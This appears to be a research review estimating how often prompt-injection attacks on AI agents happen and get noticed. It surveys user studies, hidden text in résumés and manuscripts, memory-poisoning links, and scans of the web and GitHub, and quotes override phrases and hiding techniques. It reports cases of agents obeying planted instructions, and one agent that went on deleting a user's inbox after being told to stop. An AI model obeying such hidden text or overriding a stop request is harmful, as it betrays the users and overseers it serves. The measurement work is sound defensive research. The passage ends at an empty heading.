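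No users took part in the competition that *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) presents as proof that attackers can hijack an agent without the user ever noticing. The competition shows only that a language model found nothing suspicious in a reply. A real user might also glance at the list of actions on the screen or remember an upcoming deadline. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in claiming that users would never notice.

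Competitors also knew more than real attackers would, and the organisers switched off the extra filters that some vendors put around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Even a much lower rate could be useful to a criminal, since someone who sends the same email to 10,000 assistants can expect one success at a rate of 0.01%.

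The models in the competition date from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all of these models and on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may well be harder to manipulate, but that would not make the attacks that still succeed easier to notice.

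### People working with a manipulated model

Few researchers have tested whether people notice a manipulated model. The largest study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), recruited 303 people online and gave each three tasks to do with an agent, such as answering email or planning a trip. Every task contained an attack, and in the researchers' own checks the attacks nearly always worked. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

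After the last task, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Among people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something and 2.7% could describe the attack. A pop-up that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious raised these figures to 25% and 17.2%.

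Li and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of participants, but that does not fit their other numbers. They report two sets of group sizes, and with either set the percentages would add up to at most about 55 people who noticed. Yet they also count 85 of the 303 participants as having perceived an attack. The percentages probably refer to single tasks. If so, 28% of participants noticed something at least once, a much higher share than the headline figure suggests.

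Every task contained an attack, so the study did not measure how many people would have called a properly working agent's output questionable. The participants were handling invented mail and money, and might have looked more closely at their own. Li and colleagues conclude that technical experts did worse than other users, but the gap under the weakest warning, 6.8% against 9.6%, could easily be chance.

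The pop-up raised the rate of noticing from 9.8% to 50% when the agent was searching the web, but only from 9.3% to 15% when it was handling email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can quickly open a search result to see whether it supports an answer, but to find a leak by email, she would have to work out what the agent had sent and to whom.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), Lit, Crowder and colleagues watched 15 people set up a Windows computer with the help of a security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Participants were most suspicious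 of advice that contradicted what they already knew, for example about screen locks, and tended to accept the advice to run several antivirus programs at once. As the title suggests, people can follow advice they doubt, so these numbers overstate how many were fooled.

### Reading the log and approving the actions

A careful user could read the agent's list of actions as well as its reply, as long as the list was short enough to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies of 12 people each. The studies involved no attacker, only an agent that sometimes made mistakes. One participant ordered food through the agent, read in its log that three items had gone into the basket, and believed it, but the basket held only two.

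The researchers then designed a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A manipulated agent could easily give the same impression, since it may do nearly all of the task properly.

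Many agents also ask for permission before they act, which can give the user a chance to stop an attack, but users may approve actions they did not request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group of about 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and mostly chose "ask me". In that group, 148 of about 245 unrequested actions went ahead, 133 of them with the participant's approval. People who had to approve every action separately did better, but still let through roughly 40% of the unrequested actions.

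Reading the requests was the whole task for Yan's participants, but people at work often stop reading them. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Others supervise closely. The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it and reviewed the result. A shop employee with 500 emails to get through is unlikely to supervise an agent that closely.

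A user supervising an agent can prevent harm without understanding what is going on. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 people on web pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Like prompt injections, these designs push an agent towards something its user does not want. People supervising an agent avoided the pre-ticked boxes 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone, yet they reported noticing fewer manipulative designs overall. They often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. If the shop's employee stopped the agent for that reason during an attack, she would protect the customers' addresses, and nobody would record an attack.

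### Harms that come to light later

The best argument against the idea that most attacks stay hidden is that a user who misses an attack as it happens may still discover the damage. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code. They readily spotted the fault when an automatic check failed. When the faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 cases, and in 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In Tang and colleagues' study, 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected an extra item in their shopping basket.

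Many harms from a manipulated model would eventually become visible. Suppose that 9% of victims notice at the time and half of the others find the damage later. About 54% would then know that something had gone wrong, nearly all of them because of the damage. But most kinds of damage also have an ordinary explanation, so the victims might not suspect an attacker.

| Harm | What could reveal it | What the victim may blame |
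|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | A reminder from the supplier | A mistyped number or a forged invoice |
| Deleted file | Somebody needs it | A colleague, or a mistake by the agent |
| Deadline email marked as read | The deadline passes | Their own forgetfulness |
| Inflated price for a trip | Probably nothing | Nobody |
| Copied customer addresses | Scam calls, perhaps months later | A leak at another company |

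Victims may not suspect an attacker if they approved the harmful action themselves. In Yan's study, users had approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead. A worker who sees in the records that she approved a bad payment will probably conclude that she was careless, and she may prefer not to tell anyone.

Agents also do harm without any attacker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and continue after she told it to stop. Anyone who has heard a few such stories will suspect the agent made a mistake when a file disappears, and will usually be right. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file by mistake in one task in 10,000, and attackers cause a deletion in one task in a million. Of every 101 deletions, 100 are mistakes. If attacks were 50 times as common, two-thirds of deletions would still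 be mistakes, and a victim with no other clue would still do best to assume the agent made one. Victims who reasoned this way would report no attacks at either rate.

No study described here followed real victims to see whom they blamed. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues. Among participants who noticed something under the weakest warning, fewer than a third could describe the attack when asked at the end of a session of about 40 minutes. A shop owner who discovers a loss weeks later has less information than a paid volunteer, but more reason to investigate.

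Some users will report an attack when there was none. An employee who approved a bad payment, for example, has a motive to say that somebody must have hacked the assistant. As more people hear of prompt injection, more of them will blame it for ordinary errors, and surveys could count these false reports as attacks.

Thefts of money are the hardest to mistake for an innocent error, because the money ends up in somebody's account. A company that finds a payment to a stranger will suspect a crime, even if it wrongly concludes that the thief used a forged invoice. Its bank may also see other customers paying the same account. A large wave of thefts through manipulated agents would therefore probably be recorded as fraud, but attributed to another method. Copied customer addresses leave no such trail, and the customers may never learn that the shop has an AI assistant.

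## When the harm is a wrong decision

A manipulated model can also do harm by making a wrong decision, without any data being stolen. When a customer's address leaks from the furniture shop, the customer may never find out, but the stolen data is at least somewhere it should not be.

In the doctored CV example, suppose the recruiter has a model rank 200 applicants and interviews the top ten. The applicant with the hidden text deserves to come 40th but comes third, which pushes the woman who would have come tenth down to eleventh. She gets the same rejection email as 189 others and cannot see the CV that displaced hers. The shortlist looks plausible to the recruiter, who will conclude only that the model sometimes ranks people wrongly if the third candidate interviews badly. Because no data leaked and no system went down, the event would hardly count as a breach. A courier firm could lose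 a customer in much the same way if a planted instruction made a shop owner's AI assistant recommend its competitor.

In a court case, each side receives the other's documents. In August 2026 Techdirt reported that a judge in Connecticut had found instructions in tiny white text in a motion, directing any AI model that read it to agree with the plaintiff. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, said he was auditing the court's AI systems. Job applicants and rival sellers, by contrast, have no right to see the documents that compete with theirs.

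These attacks do leave one useful piece of evidence, the document itself. It comes from outside and usually stays on file, so researchers can search it for hidden text without waiting for a victim to complain. They can also count the documents without any, and so calculate the rate that Kumar and colleagues could not get from public disclosures.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a company that sells recruiting software. Of these, 83,277 came from its candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

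The researchers built two detectors. The first searches a PDF for text that people can't see, such as type smaller than four points or lettering almost the same colour as the page. The model GPT-5 then reads only the suspicious passages and judges whether each is an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as part of a watermark. The second detector gives GPT-5 images of the pages and the text extracted from the file, and GPT-5 identifies words that appear only in the extracted text. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the candidate-matching set and checked some of the results by hand.

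| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

If the checked résumés are typical, about 683 of the first detector's 793 flags were correct, a precision of 86.1%. The second detector was more precise, at 92.7%, but cost 134 times as much to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the first on the whole collection, where it flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. At 86.1% precision, about 1,750 of those would be real attempts, or 0.9% of the collection. They measured the precision only on the candidate-matching set, so the correction may not fit the older résumés.

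Missed cases would raise the figure. The second detector found 41 real attempts that the first had overlooked, 6% on top of the 683. The same proportion across the whole collection would bring the total to about 1,850. A larger uncertainty comes from the résumés that neither detector flagged. Zhang and colleagues concluded that missed attempts are rare because they found none in a sample of 100, but, as with the Enron emails, a sample that small is weak evidence. Up to about 3% of the unflagged résumés, or more than 1,800, could still contain hidden text. The true rate in this group could therefore be from just over 1% to about 4%.

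Zhang and colleagues' figures show a spike followed by a decline, although they summarise the trend as a noticeable recent increase. In the older set, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the candidate-matching set, the share fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that publicity about prompt injection spread the idea and that applicants later became afraid of getting caught.

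The hidden text only added data in 90.5% of flagged résumés in the candidate-matching set and 95.7% in the older one. Most often this was a list of skills, but some applicants pasted in the job advertisement's requirements or invented experience. The remaining résumés, about 140 in all, gave the model instructions. Some contained the words "Hire Me", while others told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend the candidate.

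A company that relied on ordinary prompt-injection detectors would have missed nearly all of this. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found five of the 100, another found seven, and the third found 87 but flagged almost every résumé. The test favoured the new detectors, because both had already caught all 100. But the ordinary detectors would struggle with any sample like this one, because they look for commands, and a hidden list of programming languages reads like part of a résumé.

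Nobody measured whether the hidden text worked. The résumés came without records of who got an interview or a job, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test attacks on live hiring systems, to avoid harming applicants. Some of the hidden skills may also have been real ones that the applicant could have listed openly. The study gives good evidence that people often try to influence automated screening, but no evidence of how many honest applicants lost an interview as a result.

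### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

A paper's acceptance at a journal or conference depends on a few expert reviewers, and some of them have a chatbot do the reviewing. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML, a large AI conference, rejected 497 papers because the people who submitted them had broken its rules on AI use while reviewing other papers. Authors therefore have some reason to include text in their papers addressed to a chatbot.

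Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported hidden instructions in 17 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Instructions such as "do not highlight any negatives" appeared in white or tiny type. One co-author said the paper would be withdrawn, while another defended the text as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI. The AI Incident Database lists all 17 papers as a single incident.

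Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the web for typical phrases on 7 July and found 18 such papers. Seven used exactly the same two sentences, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. Lin found none on four other preprint sites or in published papers. He treats the 18 as a lower bound, because authors can include the text in the version sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

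There is still no better count than Lin's 18, which the September 2026 review *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites. Individual cases have since turned up in places where he found none. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, who investigates suspect papers, searched Google Scholar for such prompts out of curiosity. He found one inside a figure in an SSRN preprint, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The journal version omits the text, as Lin's explanation would predict. In another case the hidden text reached print, and Taylor & Francis retracted the paper, citing a breach of its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

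Conferences also treat the practice as misconduct, not as a security problem. ICLR, another large AI conference, considers a hidden instruction an attempt at collusion between author and reviewer, which violates its code of ethics. For its 2026 conference, ICLR received 19,525 submissions and rejected 779 without a full review for breaking various rules, but its published account does not include the number that contained hidden instructions. It mainly enforced its AI rules by looking for AI-written reviews and invented references. During the same review process, somebody used a software flaw in OpenReview, the site that manages the reviews, to collect the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR (2025) gave the date it learned of the flaw and the size of the leak, which covered more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference. By contrast, it covered attempts to manipulate models in a paragraph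 of a policy.

### Whether the hidden text changes a review

Several teams have tested such instructions in simulated reviews. In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) used four versions of one urology paper, three with deliberate flaws. Adding a sentence in white text that recommended acceptance raised the average score Gemini 2.0 Flash gave from 2.5 to 5 out of 5. Across the three models tested, the share of reviews that recommended acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100%.

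Those models are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, on 898 conference papers. They used a custom font that displays ordinary words to a human reader, while a computer reading the same text extracts an instruction to give only a positive review. The instruction raised many low-scoring papers to a rating good enough for acceptance, although its success varied sharply between model families. The first résumé detector would probably miss this trick because the letters on the page have a normal size and colour.

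Some headline results overstate what an author could achieve. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which four models each reviewed 180 medical manuscripts, then reviewed them again with a hidden sentence asking for the opposite of their first recommendation. The models changed their recommendation in 84% of cases (608 of 720). But they had first recommended accepting most of the manuscripts, so 643 of the hidden sentences asked for rejection, which no author would do. Of the 77 that asked for acceptance, 58 worked (75%). A warning to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript reduced the overall success rate only to 77%, but it reduced the rate for sentences asking for acceptance to 40% (31 of 77).

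Models often rate papers highly without being manipulated. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of the hidden instructions found on arXiv, and the model gave a very high rating with or without it. The model also didn't follow the instruction to leave out negative points. Lin found that hidden instructions had no effect if the person using the model asked for criticism.

None of these tests involved a real editorial decision, in which other reviewers and an editor also have a say. If one of four reviewers relied on a model, and the hidden text raised that model's score from 4 to 8 out of 10, the paper's average would rise by one point, which could get a borderline paper accepted but not a bad one.

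The reviewer would be best placed to report the attack. In Tomazini and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 spotted the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them. A reviewer who got such a refusal would know that someone had tried to manipulate the model, but at many journals she could not report it without admitting that she had broken the rules by using AI.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

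A company can also influence a decision weeks before anyone makes it. Many AI assistants save notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) describes web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the owner of the furniture shop clicked such a button on a courier firm's blog, her assistant might favour that firm when she later asked it to compare couriers. She would have no reason to connect the advice with the blog, and the rival couriers would not know that she had asked.

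Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic for 60 days and found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for building the buttons are freely available. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) reports over 50 companies, apparently a mix-up between prompts and companies.

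Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its count covers only links sent by email, so it would miss a button that a visitor clicked on the website itself. As with résumés, the traces are easy to find. The link contains the full instruction, and the settings of an assistant such as Copilot list what it has saved, but a user would check that list only if she already distrusted the advice.

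### An old trick or a new exploit

Whether these cases should be counted as model-level exploits is debatable, and hidden skill lists are the hardest to classify. There is a good argument that they are an old trick applied to new software. In 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés, applicants were already hiding keywords to fool software that searched for matching words, and they did so at about the same rate in late 2025. Website owners have long used similar methods to climb search rankings, and Microsoft compares planted recommendations to search manipulation and adware. A hidden skill list also doesn't override the model's instructions. A model told to look for Java is still following that instruction when it finds the word in hidden text.

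Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count hidden data as prompt injection, because the applicant adds text to the model's input to change its output. Hiding the text is also good evidence of intent, because an applicant who only wanted the recruiter to know about a skill would make the text visible. The recruiter's decision then rests partly on text she can't see, and she would probably object if she knew.

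Concealment is a useful test, but it catches some harmless cases and misses some effective attacks. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, organisers of the 40th NeurIPS conference hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. The instructions made chatbots use telltale phrases, which exposed reviewers who had relied on a chatbot. A search for hidden text would find both these papers and those of cheating authors. Lin separates the two by who benefits. He argues that a genuine trap would call for something neutral or absurd, such as a review of a different paper, while the instructions he found all called for praise.

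Other methods manipulate AI reviewers without hiding anything in the paper. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes a program that rewords a paper's abstract to get a higher rating from an AI reviewer without changing the science. It raised ratings by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, for about a dollar per paper. The changes are hard to tell from ordinary editing. *When AI reviews science* (2026) also classifies stacked keywords, compliments and needless jargon as attacks on AI reviewers. Under that definition, much ordinary academic writing could count as an attack, since authors were using jargon to impress human reviewers long before AI.

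The choice of definition changes the count enormously.

| What counts | Résumés | Academic papers | Planted recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed leak of data | None | None | None |
| Decision shown to be wrong because of the text | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Hidden instruction to a model | About 140 of 196,682 | 18 by July 2025 | About 50 prompts from 31 companies |
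| Any text hidden from people to influence software | About 1,750 of 196,682 | At least 18 | At least 50 prompts |
| Any wording chosen to please a model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

If hidden text is spread evenly among applicants, a recruiter with 200 applications has about an 84% chance of receiving at least one résumé that contains some, and about a 13% chance of receiving at least one that contains a hidden instruction.

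Hidden instructions are the clearest cases of model-level exploitation, because they work only on software that follows instructions written in ordinary language. Hidden data counts only if a language model read it and ranked the applicant higher as a result, although an applicant who loses a place to it is harmed whatever kind of software did the ranking. Zhang and colleagues do not report which résumés a language model read, so the true number of cases in their collection could be much lower than 1,750.

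Employers or recruiting firms could measure the effect of hidden text by ranking old résumés twice, once as submitted and once with the hidden text removed, much as Tomazini and colleagues did with manuscripts. This would affect no real applicant. If the order rarely changed, most of the 1,750 would be failed attempts, which would explain the lack of complaints from rejected applicants. If it changed often, many people would have lost interviews without knowing why.

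## What scans of the web and GitHub find

An indirect prompt injection has to be placed where a model will read it, and if that place is public, researchers can read it too. They can search public websites for hidden instructions, much as they searched résumés, and they can also search GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss problems with it.

A scan of the web or GitHub counts attempts to manipulate AI models. It doesn't depend on a surviving log, a victim who notices harm or a company that reports it, so it avoids all five steps between an exploit and a statistic. But it doesn't show whether a model ever read or followed the text.

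### From a billion addresses to 285 websites

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They used about half of the October 2025 copy from Common Crawl, a free archive that copies a large part of the public web every month.

The researchers first collected phrases that attackers use, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, from research papers, blog posts and industry reports. They swapped in synonyms until they had 3,963 phrases. Running a language model over a billion pages would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm that searches for all the phrases in a single pass. It found 27,860 matches on 999 hosts.

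Many of these matches were harmless, because a tutorial about prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. The researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surroundings and position, and inspected a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what false matches usually looked like. They then worked through the remaining groups and reviewed any unclear matches individually. They counted text only if it worked as an instruction to a machine, not as a quotation or explanation. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

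Other teams use a language model to screen pattern matches before people review them. Google did this in its search of Common Crawl, published in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. Its Gemini model classified each suspicious passage by intent and by whether it fit the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

Khodayari and colleagues found about ten instructions per million addresses, on one host in 87,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. The extra cases help to describe what people write, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because the researchers retrieved only matching records from those two services.

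### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by purpose. Some have more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
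| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Few of these instructions come from people we would normally call attackers. In the Common Crawl set, the site's own operator had written 81% of them, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other posts by users. A site owner who tells AI scrapers to return random numbers is interfering with someone else's model, which the company running the scraper might call an attack and the owner would probably call self-defence.

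Data theft, the purpose closest to a breach, accounts for 13 instructions, fewer than one in a thousand. Nine tell the model to reveal its own operating instructions, and four tell it to reveal secrets. Among the disruptive instructions, 157 contain commands, such as deleting a database, that would do serious damage if an agent with enough access ran them.

Google reached a similar view. Most of what it found was pranks, guidance for AI-written summaries, attempts to promote a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of instructions were aimed at theft, and some were meant to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page. Google judged most of the malicious ones to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw few that used the more advanced theft techniques researchers published in 2025, which suggests that criminals had not yet adopted them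 at scale.

Google also repeated the search on several monthly copies of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This figure is hard to interpret because Google published no counts. An increase from 25 malicious instructions to 33 could easily be due to chance, while an increase from 2,500 to 3,300 would be a real trend.

Security companies describe the same web in more alarming terms. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, concludes that criminals are actively using attacks that manipulate AI models. Its best example is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments, which contains 24 separate hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Other pages tried to make agents buy running shoes or send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

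These cases show that some people plant instructions for money. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a page had fooled an ad-review system in actual use. It reports that 28.6% of its detections were attempts to get irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get forbidden content approved, but it doesn't give the total number of detections.

Forcepoint, another security company, also found attempts to trigger payments. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the same wording on several websites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues' data suggest that site owners could simply have copied one another's settings, as academics apparently copied hidden sentences from one another's papers. Just 54 templates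 account for 95% of the instructions in their data, and one of the most common, which tells AI systems to repeat a fixed string forever, appears on 1,018 hosts.

### Why phrase matching failed on GitHub

GitHub is a more promising place to look for real attacks. Many projects now have an agent that reads each new problem report (an "issue") or proposed code change (a "pull request"). Anyone with an account can write the text it reads, and the agent may hold passwords or be able to run commands.

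Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, first tried the method that Khodayari and colleagues had used on the web. They searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by the projects' owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false positives. In 53 of these, the phrase matched ordinary English by coincidence. Programmers often discuss prompt injection, and another 29 matches came from reports or discussions of security flaws, while 12 were tests of software that detects injections.

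Nakibly and Babo, who work at Radware, looked for hidden text instead of particular wording. GitHub lets people include comments that it doesn't display, so an agent reading the raw text sees them but a maintainer reading the web page doesn't. The researchers searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and ordinary comments for these hidden comments. Their data included every public issue and pull request from June to September 2026, plus a partial archive going back to August 2025.

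| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Everything searched | 142,716,078 |
| Contains hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| A fast language model flags it as aimed at an AI | 34,448 |
| A stronger model agrees | 13,141 |
| The text did not come from the project's own form | 5,251 |
| A person confirms it | 2,281 |

The check in the fifth row removed 60% of what the two models had agreed on. Many projects have a standard form for new issues, and GitHub copies any hidden notes in the form into each new issue. Without this check, Nakibly and Babo would have counted a project's note to contributors thousands of times and attributed it to the contributors.

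The models were also poor at recognising attacks. They labelled 1,019 of the remaining 5,251 items as attacks, but human reviewers confirmed only 32 of those and found 11 more among items the models had labelled as something else. Any published count based only on a model's labels could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 or 30.

Missed attacks are a bigger problem, because people reviewed only what the models had passed on. The first model rejected about 4.87 million items with hidden text. If one in every 100,000 of those was an attack, it missed about 49, more than Nakibly and Babo confirmed. Attackers might even cause such errors deliberately, since the screening model, GPT-5.6 Luna, later obeyed some of the same attacks in the researchers' own tests. During screening, the researchers had marked the hidden text off as data and told the model never to follow it, which should help but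 is not reliable protection.

### The 43 attacks

Two-thirds of the 2,281 confirmed items are notes from projects to their own agents, for example to claim a task so that another agent leaves it alone. A further 374 steer what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews, and 345 restrict agents or try to expose them. Only 43 are attacks, meaning texts that try to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests. That is one in 3.3 million of the items scanned. Nakibly and Babo also found four attacks in the introductory files of the two million most popular projects.

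Nineteen of the 43 try to steal passwords or other secrets that the agent can reach, and 16 try to get it to do something that benefits the attacker. The other eight try to mislead the agent, for instance by telling a triage agent (one that sorts new issues) that somebody has already approved an issue.

One account posted 11 of the 43, all on the same day and in its own projects, where they would reach the AI agents of people who came to help. Without these 11, the monthly totals from June to September, the period with complete data, are 4, 5, 8 and 4, with no sign of growth. Hidden text aimed at AI more than doubled as a share of new items over the same months, but the friendly notes account for the increase.

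Researchers may have written some of the 43, since six send the stolen data to services popular with security testers. Nakibly and Babo still count these six because such services can receive real secrets, but they exclude 11 declared tests that could do no harm.

The attacks were also unevenly spread, so the average of one in 3.3 million understates the rate for some projects. Most GitHub items belong to projects where no agent reads them. Nineteen of the 43 attacks were aimed at projects of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which were early and public users of such agents. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, received four. GitHub numbers a project's items in order, and the first and last of these four attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart. That makes three attacks after the first in about 7,300 items, or one in about 2,400, which is more than a thousand times the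 average rate. Gemini CLI is an extreme case, since no other project received as many, but the overall average is no reason for the maintainers of a well-known project with a public agent to feel safe.

In nine of the 43 attacks, the attacker named the target agent's real tools or output fields, which they could have learned only by reading the project's configuration. Few of the instructions on the web show such targeted preparation.

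Most attacks stayed online, and the hidden text of 34 was still there on 10 November 2026. The account that posted the 11 bait issues had removed seven of them itself, and only one attacked project had deleted anything. Maintainers may never have noticed the text, but they may also have closed the issue and seen no reason to delete it, so the lack of deletions is weak evidence that attacks go unseen.

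### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions they had found by asking 13 models to summarize web pages that contained them. They used 100 different instructions and presented each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then read every answer to see whether the model had followed the hidden instruction.

| Form of the page | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to answer properly |
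|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all formatting removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot that keeps the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Server's full response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The form in which a model receives a page matters because most of the instructions were invisible on the original. The source code shows a model that a sentence has a font size of zero or sits inside a comment. Plain text removes those signs, so the sentence looks like any other. Small models did worst on plain text, following the instructions in 24 of 300 trials (8%).

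The rates for the longer forms are low partly because those pages were often too long for the model to process. Leaving out the failed trials raises the rate from 1.1% to about 1.4% for source code and from 0.2% to about 0.3% for full responses, so plain text is still the riskiest form. Overall, the models obeyed the hidden instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). In six cases, a model pointed out the hidden instruction and then followed it.

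In these trials, the models could only write a summary. The instructions they followed were often harmless, such as to answer in German, and a model that follows one of those might still refuse to make a payment. The trials also lacked the protections that a finished product may have.

Nakibly and Babo used more realistic conditions. They ran each of their 43 attacks against five models acting as the targeted agent, with simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out eight of the 43, or 19%. In some cases it sent information about its environment to an attacker's address, and in others it applied the attacker's labels. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra carried out none. When the researchers removed the hidden comments, no model did anything the attacker wanted.

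The 19% matters because a company is likely to choose a small, cheap model for an agent that reads every new issue. Seven of the eight successful attacks were against agents that sort issues. No attack succeeded against the other four models, but that result is less certain because the researchers tried each attack only once on each model. They also judged attacks that need several steps by the first step alone.

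Nakibly and Babo did not test live systems, so none of this shows how the real agents responded. They report no case in which a project lost a secret, but they do describe one harmless live success. A software project had put a hidden note in its form asking any agent that filled it in to name its tool and model, and in the pull request they examined, the agent did. Forged verdicts would be the easiest attacks to follow up because the labels an agent applies are public, whereas a stolen password would leave little or no visible trace on GitHub.

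The number of successful attacks also depends on how many models read the text, which no scan measures. If 100,000 assistants read a page and 1% follow its planted instructions, that single finding represents 1,000 successful attacks. If only search engines visit the page, it represents none. Khodayari and colleagues found that planted instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites and much more common beyond the top 100,000, so the average finding probably has few readers.

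### Decoys

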